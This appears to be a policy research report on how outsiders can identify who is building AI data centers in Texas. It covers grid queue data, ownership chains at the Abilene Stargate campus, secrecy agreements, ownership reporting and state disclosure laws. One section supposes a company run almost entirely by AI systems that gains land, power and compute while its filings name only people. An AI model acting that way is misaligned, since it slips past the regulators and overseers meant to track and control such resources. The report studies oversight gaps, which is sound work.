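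Forecasts affect bills more directly in PJM because it holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years and buys enough to meet expected demand. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion in auction charges to data centers, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. If some of the expected data centers never open, other customers may have paid for power plants that nobody needed.

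Utilities give investors a different set of numbers. According to Data Center Frontier, American Electric Power reported in its first-quarter 2026 results that its Texas subsidiary had 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030, 88% of it from data centers and crypto mines. The subsidiary's active pipeline included 78 data center requests totaling 52 GW, an average of 667 MW each. CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, expected about 14 GW to be eligible for Batch Zero and its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

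AEP Texas's 41 GW is hard to reconcile with ERCOT's April report, which counts only 22 GW of load in the whole ERCOT region that had met the requirements for agreements but did not yet have approval to energize. The most likely explanation is that AEP counts contracts for projects that hadn't yet met ERCOT's requirements. Utilities also have a reason to sound optimistic, since they earn a return on the lines and substations they build. Still, their statements narrow the load's location to one company's territory, and securities law discourages them from making false claims.

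### What an outsider can infer about one project

An outsider can use the totals to put a rough ceiling on the chances of a 300 MW request in Texas. The queue held 39.6 GW in April 2023. Three years later, large loads with approval to energize came to about 9 GW, including any that had joined the queue since. So at most 23% of the capacity in the 2023 queue had approval by then. The all-time peaks imply that at most 15% had ever drawn power. Some of the rest may only be late, but the true shares could also be much lower.

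That average covers very different projects. A project with a five-year customer and posted security is much more likely to be built than one without a study, but outsiders usually can't tell which kind a particular site is.

Even a famous project is hard to find in the queue totals. Utility Dive reports that Microsoft said in June 2026 it planned to build a 2 GW data center in Pecos, in west Texas. Henry's *Large Load Update* shows that ERCOT's queue already had 80 data centers and crypto mines above 1 GW the previous October, so one more would barely change the totals. The totals alone don't show whether Microsoft had applied under its own name, under another name or at all.

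Analysts who want a list of projects have to assemble it themselves. The energy data company Enverus compiled a list of 197 in Texas and predicted in June that 55 of them, totaling 21.7 GW, would get into Batch Zero, according to *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026). Six weeks later, ERCOT's preliminary count was 326 eligible projects totaling 205 GW. Some of the difference is because Enverus tried to predict which developers would post security and submit everything on time, while ERCOT had so far checked only studies and models. But ERCOT's count also exceeded Enverus's entire list by 129 projects. Unless many of those were separate requests for the same site, Enverus had missed more than a hundred projects, even though it specializes in finding them.

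## Whose name is on the request

The company that signs a connection request may own only the land. A second company may put up the buildings, a third may buy the chips, and a fourth may rent them to train its models. Knowing the name on the request is therefore not enough to identify who is building AI.

### Seven roles at one campus

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is best known as OpenAI's flagship data center. It has eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. The table lists the separate roles in the project.

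| Role | What it involves | Company in Abilene | Where the name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Owns or controls the site | Lancium | City announcement |
| Developer | Finances and constructs the buildings | Crusoe, with two investment firms | Company announcements |
| Customer of record | Signs the utility's paperwork | Probably Lancium | Not in ERCOT's public data |
| Building operator | Runs power and cooling | Probably Crusoe | State air permit files |
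| Chip owner | Buys the chips | Oracle | Press reports |
| Cloud tenant | Rents the computing power | OpenAI | Press reports |
| End user of the compute | Runs its own work on the chips | OpenAI | Press reports |

Lancium, an energy technology company, built a 200 MW substation on its land and started on a 1 GW one, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025). Lancium leases part of the land to Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner. Crusoe is funding the buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips and lease their computing power to OpenAI, according to a news report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes.

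Lancium is the most likely customer of record because it supplies the power infrastructure. In a presentation filed with the PUCT, Lancium said that ERCOT and the local utility, AEP, had fully approved the 1,200 MW. But a Lancium subsidiary or Crusoe could have signed the agreement instead.

The tenant's name came out slowly. Crusoe did not name a tenant when it announced the campus in June 2024, according to Bisnow. The following January, Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that had worked on the financing, said in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) that a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" had leased all of the first 206 MW. The city's announcement in March 2025 called the expansion "Project Radiance" and named Lancium and Crusoe, but no tenant. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for an economic development award, names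 Oracle but not OpenAI, although it explains that Project Radiance is also known as Stargate 1.

State air permit files use yet another name, the Longhorn Data Center. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025) shows that a permit for its power plant passed from Abilene DC 1, LLC to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association in June 2025. The association's general counsel has a Crusoe email address, and the transfer forms mention neither Oracle nor OpenAI. Crusoe is the applicant in the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, while another commission notice names the association. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, an outside attempt to trace the plant's ownership, lists only the association and Crusoe.

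Anyone who recognizes the name Stargate can connect it to OpenAI, but the name is an unreliable guide to ownership. According to the report that Siegler quotes, the Stargate venture itself had not invested in the site. The city doesn't reliably identify the company either, because Crusoe announced a separate 900 MW campus in Abilene for Microsoft in March 2026. Omaira Garcia, whose house is about 500 yards from the power plant, told Floodlight (2026) that nobody informed her of OpenAI's plans until well after construction began.

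### Project companies and code names

Developers commonly set up a new company for each site. A lender can then secure its loan on that one project, and if the project fails, the developer's other assets are better protected. The practice also puts an unfamiliar name on the deed. In Haskell County, north of Abilene, the county's tax agreement for a data center is with Haskell DC Owner, LLC, a Delaware company. The agreement's file name includes the name Crusoe.

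Delaware doesn't require a limited liability company to list its owners when it forms. Texas asks an out-of-state company for the names of its managers when it registers to do business, so an outsider can look them up, but a manager can be another company registered in another state.

Even a correct name can go out of date. Crusoe developed Project Goodnight in the Texas Panhandle and then agreed to sell it to Google, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. Amended tax filings in Armstrong County added gas turbines and batteries to the plans but left out some details from earlier versions.

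Code names make records harder to match with one another. The Abilene campus, or part of it, has gone by Lancium Clean Campus, Project Radiance, Project Ludicrous, Longhorn Data Center and Stargate 1. Someone who searched state permits for "Stargate" could easily miss the Longhorn files.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret, before describing a project to them.

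The best evidence of how common this is comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent public records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center. They found that 25 of 31 localities (81%) had at least one agreement with a data center company, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

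Other accounts of the research give different numbers. VCOG, the Virginia Coalition for Open Government, gives 31 of 35 localities. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) gives 25 of 31 but describes them as projects. The university's description is probably the safest, since it is closest to the research. Under that description, 81% isn't the share of data centers under an NDA, because a county with ten projects and one agreement counts the same as a county with ten agreements.

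Bonds's students had earlier surveyed the area around Fredericksburg, Virginia, where secrecy agreements often hid a project's size and its energy and water demands, and sometimes even the company's name (Uphaus, 2024). Officials may not know exactly what they have promised to keep secret. Pennsylvania's economic development secretary signed an agreement with Amazon covering anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential", according to *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* (Huangpu, 2026).

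Huangpu's newsroom, Spotlight PA, used records requests to find at least eight agreements in Pennsylvania. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reports agreements in four communities. Reporters in Louisiana found at least 54 agreements that elected officials had signed since early 2024, though some concern other kinds of business. These are minimum counts, and nobody can turn them into rates without knowing how many projects had no agreement.

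In Louisiana, the practice extends to the governor, Jeff Landry, who signed an agreement with Meta's data center subsidiary in April 2024 (Type Investigations, 2026). A resident of northwest Louisiana asked her mayor and state legislators about a different planned development, but all of them had signed NDAs and none gave her an answer (Type Investigations, 2026). She learned what the project was on February 23, when Landry announced a $12 billion Amazon data center.

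### Public records laws and their exemptions

An NDA doesn't normally override a state's public records law. In Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, a developer asked Larry Padora, who chairs the commissioners, to sign one. He signed it even though the county's lawyer had warned the company that residents could request the agreement.

But public records laws usually exempt trade secrets and other confidential business information, so an official can refuse a request without relying on the NDA. Some Virginia localities cited exemptions when Bonds asked for records of data centers' water and electricity use. He took two counties to court, and both agreed before a hearing to release the records. Their reasons for refusing may not have been strong, but a resident who couldn't go to court would not have learned this.

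Electricity records are also shielded from disclosure because public records laws generally apply to government bodies, and most large utilities are private companies. A Maryland bill would bring utilities under the state's public records law, according to LegiList's *SB 853* (2026). By contrast, the sponsor of a North Dakota bill against NDAs proposed letting city-owned utilities negotiate with large customers in private, as investor-owned utilities and cooperatives already can. In Texas, customer information that reaches ERCOT is confidential by statute.

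### How two names came out

Padora learned at his confidential meeting that Amazon would be the end user of a planned data center in Kline Township. He kept that to himself until the company announced it, but by his account "everybody knew it was Amazon" once the buyer recorded the deed. The deed evidently led to a name that people recognized. They would have learned much less from a deed to something like Haskell DC Owner, LLC.

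A consulting firm working with Crusoe applied to the state for a permit to run ten gas turbines for data centers in Abilene. The application gave the same address as Project Ludicrous, a Crusoe development that many people took to be the first Stargate location, as DatacenterDynamics reports. The shared address linked the power plant to Crusoe, but the link to OpenAI came from press coverage.

### Reasons for secrecy

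Developers' most concrete argument for NDAs is that if landowners find out a large technology company wants a site, they can raise their prices, and competitors can work out the company's business plans. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Huangpu that restaurants and big retailers use NDAs for the same reason.

Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data center developer Applied Digital, gave a different reason for using NDAs in the NPR story carried by Michigan Public. His company is publicly traded, so news of a large new campus could move its share price, and an NDA helps keep officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Cummins also said he would like to stop using NDAs because they feel "sneaky to people". Microsoft has cited security as well as commercial information, according to GeekWire.

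Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argues that NDAs let officials learn more, because companies won't share their plans without them. But residents don't benefit from any extra information until officials can pass it on. Craig High, a township supervisor in Pennsylvania who refused to sign, told Huangpu that by the time people hear about a project, it may have too much momentum to stop. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, says secrecy gives developers an advantage as they go from county to county looking for the best deal.

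The land and share-price arguments for secrecy lose most of their force once a developer controls the land and has announced the project. Applied Digital told North Dakota legislators that an NDA there had lasted about six weeks and ended as the company entered permitting, according to *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (Beach, 2026). In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, state officials signed NDAs with the same company in December 2024, and the state announced the 300 MW project in May 2026, after a local board had approved the deal. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives still wouldn't release the environmental study.

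Large projects can also go ahead without NDAs. West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, refused to use them for a $10 billion data center and posted the land, water and power agreements online. In March 2026, Microsoft announced in *Putting communities first* that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, though this promise doesn't cover utilities. A smaller developer still looking for a tenant may have more to lose from disclosure.

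### Laws against secrecy agreements

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to limit these agreements. In *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, Miller (2026) reports that only Delaware's bill had passed the legislature by late August 2026, and points to opposition from business groups.

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) prohibits state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that would keep information about large data centers from the public. The House passed it by 37 votes to 3 in June, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The bill covers sites that can use 100 MW or more, so a 99 MW site, which could run about 55,000 H100s, would be exempt.

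New Jersey's bill has no such threshold, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026), which reports that the state Senate approved it on October 29. The bill also covers agreements with the land's seller. An applicant would have to attest that it had made no secret deal as part of the purchase, and local authorities couldn't approve a project that broke the rules.

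In August, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro banned data center nondisclosure agreements at agencies he oversees. The state House voted 171 to 31 to reserve a tax exemption for data centers that pledge not to use them. A Senate committee then approved an outright ban for state and local governments, according to NCPA Staff's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (2026). Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026), a bill, would go further by voiding agreements that officials sign despite a ban and requiring their publication.

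Penalties are a main point of dispute. Under North Dakota's bill, a company could lose its permit if an official had signed an NDA with it. Supporters told legislators that the existing open records law has little force without such a penalty. Governor Kelly Armstrong replied that the law already prevents these agreements and that it makes no sense to punish a company for an official's mistake. The campaign group Public Citizen would fine the officials instead.

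A ban on secrecy agreements doesn't require anyone to name the end user. A developer could comply with New Jersey's bill and still tell the town nothing about its tenant, or apply before it has one. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, a lawyer for a proposed data center told supervisors that several end users were interested and that the developer would choose one after getting zoning approval. If that is accurate, the developer could not yet have named its end user.

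Local officials can withhold support until they know who is behind a project. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, did this with a $30 billion project, according to the AI Now Institute. But officials have to ask the right question to learn more than the first company's name. In Abilene, officials who asked who the tenant was would have learned about Oracle, but they would have learned about OpenAI only by asking whose models would run on the chips.

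### Beneficial owners

A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name appears on its documents. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The reports had to include anyone who held at least 25% of a company or had substantial control over it. They went into a database that was open to law enforcement and certain other users but not to the public.

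In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting who owns them. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report. A Delaware company that holds land for a data center therefore has no federal duty to report its owner, even if that owner is foreign.

This change matters less for the largest technology companies than for newcomers with private backers, the builders that outsiders are least likely to know about. The original rules already exempted public companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries, so Amazon could have bought land through such a subsidiary without filing a report. But even a complete ownership report wouldn't reveal a tenant. Tracing the owners of Crusoe's project companies would lead to Crusoe and its investors, but not to OpenAI, which is a customer.

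### A company that AI systems run

Suppose a lawful company wants the imaginary 300 MW site in Texas, and AI systems make nearly all its decisions. A few people own the company and sign its documents, but they approve whatever the systems recommend. The company forms a subsidiary, buys the ranchland and pays the $100,000 study fee. It hires engineers to prepare the dynamic model and posts $15 million in security.

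This would look like any other project to the utility, because none of the required documents concerns how the customer makes decisions. Data center developers regularly create new companies with a lot of money, so one would not raise the suspicion it might in another industry.

An air permit application would add a little information. The Texas form for the Abilene power plant has a field for the applicant's number of employees, but the lowest category is 0 to 20, which would also fit an ordinary project company. A person has to certify that the application is accurate, so regulators have someone to hold responsible. But that person may have had no part in choosing the site or deciding what to run there.

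Restoring the old ownership reports wouldn't solve the problem either. FinCEN's definition of substantial control included directing a company's important decisions, as the AI systems do at this company. But the reports could list only people, each with a date of birth and an address. The company would have named its shareholders and senior officers, and its report could have been entirely accurate without mentioning the AI systems.

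The company might also never file a connection request. Renting chips is faster than building a data center, and a tenant in OpenAI's position at Abilene doesn't have to deal with the utility. The electricity records would then name the landowner or developer. The cloud provider would know who paid for the computing, though it too would see a company name and a person authorized to sign.

An established company could reach the same point gradually, by letting AI systems choose its sites, negotiate its contracts and decide what to train. Its name, officers and utility account could stay the same, so it would have no reason to file anything new. An investigator could notice the change only with evidence from inside the company, such as who approves its payments and how often anyone overrules the systems.

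## What Texas Senate Bill 6 makes large users disclose

Under Senate Bill 6, a company that wants to connect a large site to the ERCOT grid must tell its utility about its land, its finances, its backup generators and any competing plans elsewhere in Texas. It doesn't have to say who owns it, who its tenant is or whose work will run on the chips.

The bill became law on June 20, 2025, according to DLA Piper (2026). It took effect immediately because both chambers had passed it by at least two-thirds, 31 to 0 in the Senate and 103 to 25 in the House. Its main provision on connections, section 37.0561 of the Utilities Code, binds customers only indirectly, by specifying what the PUCT must include in its standards for connecting large loads. The PUCT adopted those standards as rule 25.194 in September 2026.

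### Which sites the law covers

Subsection (c) lets the PUCT lower the default 75 MW threshold only for the purposes of supporting business, keeping the grid reliable, and avoiding spending on lines that end up unused. The PUCT could lower it because 50 MW sites were straining the grid, but not simply because the state wanted to know who was building AI.

The Texas Legislature applied the 75 MW threshold to the total load at a single site, so a 60 MW data center that adds 20 MW should be covered. The PUCT's March 2026 draft of the rule seems narrower. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), the draft covered new connections of at least 75 MW, expansions that bring a site to 75 MW for the first time, and additions of at least 75 MW to a site already that large. On that reading, a 100 MW data center could add 70 MW, enough for about 39,000 H100s, without having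 to meet the new standards.

### What the customer tells the utility

The table lists what each clause requires of a customer above the threshold. The information or payment always goes to the utility first.

| Clause | What the customer provides | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| (d) Similar requests | Whether it has another request in Texas that could replace or delay this one | PUCT and ERCOT, in confidence |
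| (e) Backup generation | Information about generators that can serve at least half the site's demand | ERCOT, automatically |
| (f) Study fee | At least $100,000, and more if it later asks for extra capacity | ERCOT, if it needs the record |
| (g) Site control | Proof of ownership, a lease or another legal interest | ERCOT, if it needs the record |
| (h) Financial commitment | Security, payment for construction or another accepted guarantee | ERCOT, if it needs the record |

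The clause on similar requests is meant to expose speculative requests, but a customer has to disclose another request only if its approval would lead the customer to materially change, delay or withdraw the current one. The customer may also withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details. If a company filed three requests for one data center, and each filing said only that there was a similar request somewhere in Texas, ERCOT would know that some of the capacity was duplicated but might not be able to tell that the three requests belonged together.

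A developer could also avoid disclosure by setting up a separate company for each site, since each company could truthfully say that it has only one request. This clause of the statute doesn't mention affiliates, though according to Greenberg Traurig the March draft did. That wording would have closed the gap for companies under common ownership, but it would not have revealed when two unrelated developers were competing for the same tenant.

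The clause covers all of Texas, including the parts outside ERCOT, but not other states. A developer does not have to disclose a request in Ohio, even if it would drop the Texas project as soon as the Ohio utility approved that request.

The backup clause applies once a site is connected. Under this clause, the imaginary 300 MW data center would have to report its backup generators only if they can together supply at least 150 MW on site and can't export power to the grid. ERCOT needs this information because, in an emergency, it can have the utility order the site to run its generators or cut its demand, but only after using nearly all the reserves available through the market.

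Backup capacity is also a weak clue to what a site does. A bitcoin mine can usually shut down when power is scarce and lose only the income from those hours, so it has little reason to buy 150 MW of generators. A cloud provider that has promised its customers uninterrupted service has much more reason to buy them. But a company that only trains AI models might accept interruptions too, so a lack of backup wouldn't rule out AI.

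Proof of site control can reveal a data center's developer to the utility before the developer appears in county deed records. The March draft accepted a signed option to buy or lease the land as proof, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. While the developer holds only an option, the deed still names the current owner, so a deed search would not show who was planning the data center.

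### Who can open the file

Subsection (k) gives ERCOT access to the utility's file so that it can plan transmission, but not to information the utility never requested, such as the end user's name.

The exemption from the state's public records law covers customer-specific or competitively sensitive information that ERCOT obtains this way. It doesn't mention the original file held by a city-owned utility. Because such a utility is a public body, a resident could try requesting the file, but the city might well be able to withhold it under the general exemptions for business information. The details of similar requests have stronger protection, because the PUCT must bar all utilities, including city-owned ones, from selling or sharing them with anyone except the PUCT and ERCOT.

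The law requires the PUCT to post one kind of decision online, on whether certain existing power plants may supply a new large load directly, but the posted version must leave out confidential details.

Subsection (l) prevents the PUCT from limiting the authority of cities and cooperatives to set additional requirements for large customers. A city-owned utility could probably require a developer to name its tenant before supplying power, without any change in state law. Most of the state's large private utilities have no such clause, and they have a commercial reason not to annoy a customer who might build elsewhere.

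The state has since sought more information in another way. According to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026), Governor Abbott warned in August 2026 that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, among other things. He would have had less need to ask for ownership information if the connection file already contained it.

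### From the March draft to the final rule

After a day-long workshop in January 2026, the PUCT had still not settled the amount and timing of security, the schedule for refunds or the treatment of power plants beside data centers, according to *PUCT Signals Major Changes Ahead for Large Load Interconnection in Texas* (Suazo and Lahoti, 2026). In March, PUCT Chair Thomas Gleeson proposed lower fees and more ways for developers to show that a site was ready, according to E&E News' *Texas floats plan to ease data center approvals*.

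The March draft would still have required a lot of information. Before ERCOT began its study, the customer would have signed an intermediate agreement with the utility. It would have had to submit studies of the site's soil, water and gas supply, with quarterly updates, and report its progress on permits. It would also have provided a schedule of the megawatts it would need at each stage, and described its backup generators' fuel, limits on running hours and time to reach full output.

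These details would have made a confidential request easier to match with other records. An air permit application for backup generators can give an address and an applicant's name, as in Abilene. A schedule of megawatts would show roughly how fast the operator planned to install chips. Most of these requirements went beyond the statute, so the PUCT could drop them. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) covers the final rule's fees and deadlines but not whether the PUCT kept the extra disclosure requirements.

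Much of the dispute was about money. The draft would have required security of $50,000 per megawatt before the study and a non-refundable fee of the same amount afterward. Foley & Lardner explain that any unspent security would have counted toward the fee. A customer that withdrew would have got back only 20% of what remained after the utility covered its costs.

Greenberg Traurig reports that the draft worried utilities as well as their customers. The other 80% would have reduced the utility's rate base, the investment on which regulators let it earn a return. This would have lowered other customers' bills, but also the utility's earnings.

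Developers also wanted flexibility about land. In comments filed in October 2025, the power company NRG (2025) asked the PUCT to accept options and purchase contracts as proof of site control, noting that ERCOT already accepted them from power plants. The March draft accepted options. NRG also cited a proposal by Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, to require a deposit for initial engineering of $1 million for requests up to 200 MW, plus $500,000 for each further 100 MW. Under that proposal, a 300 MW data center would pay $1.5 million, 15 times the Texas minimum study fee.

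Another objection concerned tax breaks, which typically require a company to show that its project wouldn't be viable without one. The National Law Review's *The "But For" Dilemma* (2026) warns that early commitments under the draft could make that harder to show. A company that has secured land and posted $15 million looks as though it intends to build anyway. A county would want to know that before giving up tax revenue.

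The PUCT's final rule is much easier on developers than its draft. The table applies both versions to the 300 MW site, using Greenberg Traurig's summary of the draft and Novaknown's account of the final rule.

| Term | March 2026 draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Initial study fee | $300,000, plus any actual costs above that | $100,000 |
| Non-refundable connection fee | $15 million | None |
| Delay before the utility reports unused capacity | 6 months | 24 months |
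| Security returned for unused capacity, after unpaid bills | 20% | 100% |

If the developer had posted $15 million in security, owed the utility nothing and never built the data center, it would have lost $12 million under the draft. It would get everything back under the final rule, though it would have had to tie up the money or pay a bank for a letter of credit in the meantime.

The change makes a request weaker evidence that someone will build. A company that gives up $15 million is probably serious, but one that can recover its security may not have decided whether to build. The extra 18 months also matter because the report of unused capacity is one of the few formal records from which ERCOT would learn that a project had fallen behind. The PUCT said it might change the study fee once it had more data on what studies cost, so it could still tighten that part of the rule.

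### Meter readings for each customer

Filings under Senate Bill 6 mostly record customers' plans. A July 2026 proposal would give ERCOT each large customer's meter data, which would show how much electricity the customer actually uses.

In March 2026, large loads were drawing only 43% of their approved capacity. Readings for individual customers would show which sites accounted for the gap. A site approved for 300 MW but drawing 20 MW has probably just started up or run into trouble. If it draws 280 MW, it has probably installed most of its equipment. ERCOT could use the readings to follow a site's growth from month to month.

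If a developer's earlier sites had typically reached only half the demand it requested, ERCOT could treat its next request with more caution. Comparing requested demand with actual demand would also improve estimates of computing capacity, because analysts could measure how much of the requested power a site uses instead of guessing.

Meter data would still leave the customer's identity as it was, because the account would be in the name of the customer of record.

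### The earlier register of cryptocurrency mines

Texas already asks one group of large users for more than Senate Bill 6 does. A 2023 law, Senate Bill 1929, requires large cryptocurrency mines in the ERCOT region to register with the PUCT. The person who operates the mine and signs an agreement for retail electricity must register it, according to Counsel Stack's *Large Flexible Load Registration*.

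The National Law Review's *Texas PUC Finalizes Registration Rule for Large Miners of Bitcoin* (2025) explains that a Bitcoin mine must register if it needs more than 75 MW and can interrupt at least 10% of its peak demand. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114* requires the operator to report every year the mine's location, owners, form of business and electricity demand.

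According to Haynes Boone's *Virtual Currency Mining Registration with the Public Utility Commission of Texas* (2024), the proposed version of the rule required operators to report their expected peak demand for each of the next five years, the share of their load that they could interrupt, and the previous year's actual peak and total consumption. Operators would also have reported the capacity of any backup generators, with no exception for small ones.

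A 2023 Texas law requires a bitcoin mine to tell the state who owns it, but Senate Bill 6 doesn't require this of an AI data center with the same demand. The difference probably exists because legislators wrote the 2023 law when mining was the new load that worried them. That law defines a mine as a facility that adds virtual currency transactions to a distributed ledger, so a facility that replaced its mining machines with AI chips would no longer meet the definition, even if its site, owner and power line stayed the same.

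The register could still help in a search for hidden compute, because an analyst with access to it could cross the mines off a list of suspicious loads. But someone hiding an AI data center could register it as a mine, so an inspector would have to check that the site was really mining.

Existing crypto mines had to register by February 1, 2025, and operators that fail to register can be fined up to $25,000 a day, according to Data Center Dynamics' *PUCT introduces new rules for crypto mining operations in Texas*. At the maximum rate, a year of fines would total about $9 million, a significant amount even for a large mine.

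It is hard for outsiders to judge how many mines complied. The only public measure of the industry's size in The Texas Tribune's *State utility commission sues Texas attorney general to avoid releasing data* (2025) is an ERCOT official's June 2024 estimate that mining could draw 2,600 MW, about as much as Austin uses on an above-average day. If every mine drew just over 75 MW, that would be about 34 mines. But the state had never released the exact data, which could show how many mines there are, so outsiders could not compare that number with the number of registrations.

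### The fight over releasing the register

Reporters asked for the mining data, and Attorney General Ken Paxton's office ruled that the PUCT had to release information to them. The PUCT sued Paxton in June 2025 to block the release, citing fears of terrorism, according to Ayan's *Texas Utility Regulator Sues Attorney General to Keep Crypto Mining Data Secret*.

When the PUCT adopted the register, Gleeson said the PUCT and ERCOT needed to know where the mines were and how much power they used. His statement is consistent with the lawsuit, because a regulator can need information without wanting to publish it. But the PUCT apparently had no exemption clear enough to satisfy the attorney general. Subsection (k) of Senate Bill 6 contains an explicit exemption, which leaves less room for the same dispute.

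Publishing the locations and sizes of large loads poses some security risk, because a sudden loss of several of them can disturb the grid and the list could help someone plan an attack. But ERCOT already publishes its list of planned power plants, and an attack on those plants could do at least as much damage. Large data centers are also hard to hide from anyone with satellite images.

The commercial argument for confidentiality is stronger for the clause on similar requests. A developer still negotiating for land in two counties has good reason not to tell its utility about both if the sellers could find out. It might describe the two requests as unrelated, which would make ERCOT's forecast worse. Confidentiality makes an honest answer less risky, but the law weakens this benefit by also letting the developer leave out the details.

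Texas could publish a project's name, county and megawatts once the developer has bought the land and signed its connection agreement, while keeping financial documents and equipment details confidential. Neighbors would learn the site's size before it started up. Researchers could count projects without guessing from satellite images, though they would still have to find out whose chips were inside.

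## The 2026 audit of the Texas queue

In August 2026, Texas demanded to know who owns each proposed data center, information that Senate Bill 6 doesn't require. A developer that didn't answer could lose its connection to the grid. Two earlier state surveys had carried much weaker penalties or none, and most data centers hadn't replied.

### The earlier surveys

The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, surveys data centers' water use every year. Its list has grown from 22 data centers in 2023 to 341. Answering is mandatory, but The Texas Tribune reported that only a third of those surveyed in 2024 replied and put the rate for 2025 at 17%. Inside Climate News' *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* reports that the board sent its latest survey in January 2026 and had answers from about 30% of the 341 operators by August 26.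 The 17% and 30% are probably response rates for the same survey, before and after a round of reminders.

An operator that ignores the survey commits a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $500, which only a local district attorney can enforce. Temple McKinnon, the board's director of water supply planning, told senators, "We just collect information and are aware of who did not respond."

The PUCT and the water board also ran a voluntary survey on water and power from April 2 to May 28, 2026. The Texas Tribune reports that the PUCT contacted 377 facilities and by late June had answers from 28 companies covering 92 of them, about a quarter. "Bad data, bad study," said state Representative Brad Buckley. The agencies reopened the survey for ten days in July, which brought the total to 155 facilities, 41% of those contacted.

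The voluntary survey had a higher response rate than the mandatory one. The comparison is rough because the two lists differ and a quarter of the voluntary survey's respondents weren't data centers, but the $500 fine evidently did little to encourage responses. Many answers were also incomplete. The PUCT could compare water use under different cooling systems for only 57 of the 155 facilities.

The voluntary survey asked about water, cooling, electricity demand and on-site power. Neither news outlet that described it mentions a question about owners or tenants. So even if everyone surveyed had answered fully, the state would have learned a lot about the size of these sites but little about who was behind them.

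### Why Texas had no list to write to

State officials told senators that they had no master mailing list, so they couldn't tell whether an operator had ignored the survey or never received it. The water board says no state authority keeps a complete record of data centers, according to KSST Radio's *Data Centers Transforming Texas' Electricity Market*.

Each body keeps records for its own purposes. The state's environmental agency keeps permits for generators, and the Comptroller certifies data centers that qualify for a sales tax exemption. ERCOT's queue covers proposed sites, mainly large ones, and doesn't show what is inside buildings that opened years ago. The Texas Tribune found that more than half of the planned data centers are in unincorporated areas, where the only local government is a county with little power to block development.

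Outside counts suggest that the state's lists are incomplete. Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* counts 605 existing data centers in Texas as of March 2026. If that is right, at least 228 of them never received the PUCT's survey. The Texas Tribune had to combine commercial databases to count planned projects, and it found at least 248.

### The directive of August 3

Governor Greg Abbott cited the poor response to the voluntary survey in his letter to the heads of the PUCT and ERCOT. The lack of information, he wrote, "hinders your ability to make fully informed decisions." He ordered them to verify and audit every data center advancing through ERCOT's connection process, and to obtain five categories of information from each project. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists them:

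1. Public money: tax incentives, grants, abatements and other assistance that the project has received or expects.
2. Power: projected annual and peak consumption, and progress on any on-site generation.
3. Water: projected annual and peak consumption, sources and cooling technology.
4. Neighbors: measures to limit noise, light and traffic, along with setbacks and emergency planning.
5. Ownership: the ownership and controlling interests in the project.

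The second category would help anyone estimating computing capacity, because projected annual consumption shows how heavily the developer expects to use the site. If the developer of the imaginary 300 MW data center projected 2.1 million MWh a year, the site's average draw would be 80% of its peak.

The fifth category is the first general demand in Texas that developers identify the owners of proposed data centers. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) points out that the letter didn't specify how much of the corporate structure a developer had to reveal. Meta, for example, negotiated tax breaks for its Fort Worth and El Paso data centers through Delaware companies called Winner, LLC and Wurldwide, LLC, and an answer that named only Winner, LLC would be accurate but wouldn't identify Meta. The phrase "controlling interests" suggests that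 Meta would have to name itself, but not that a developer would have to name a tenant, who may control the chips without owning any part of the project.

Abbott said that any project that failed to comply with the requirements of the PUCT, ERCOT and state law "must be denied connection to the Texas grid". Being denied connection is a far more serious threat than a $500 fine to a developer that has already bought land and ordered transformers.

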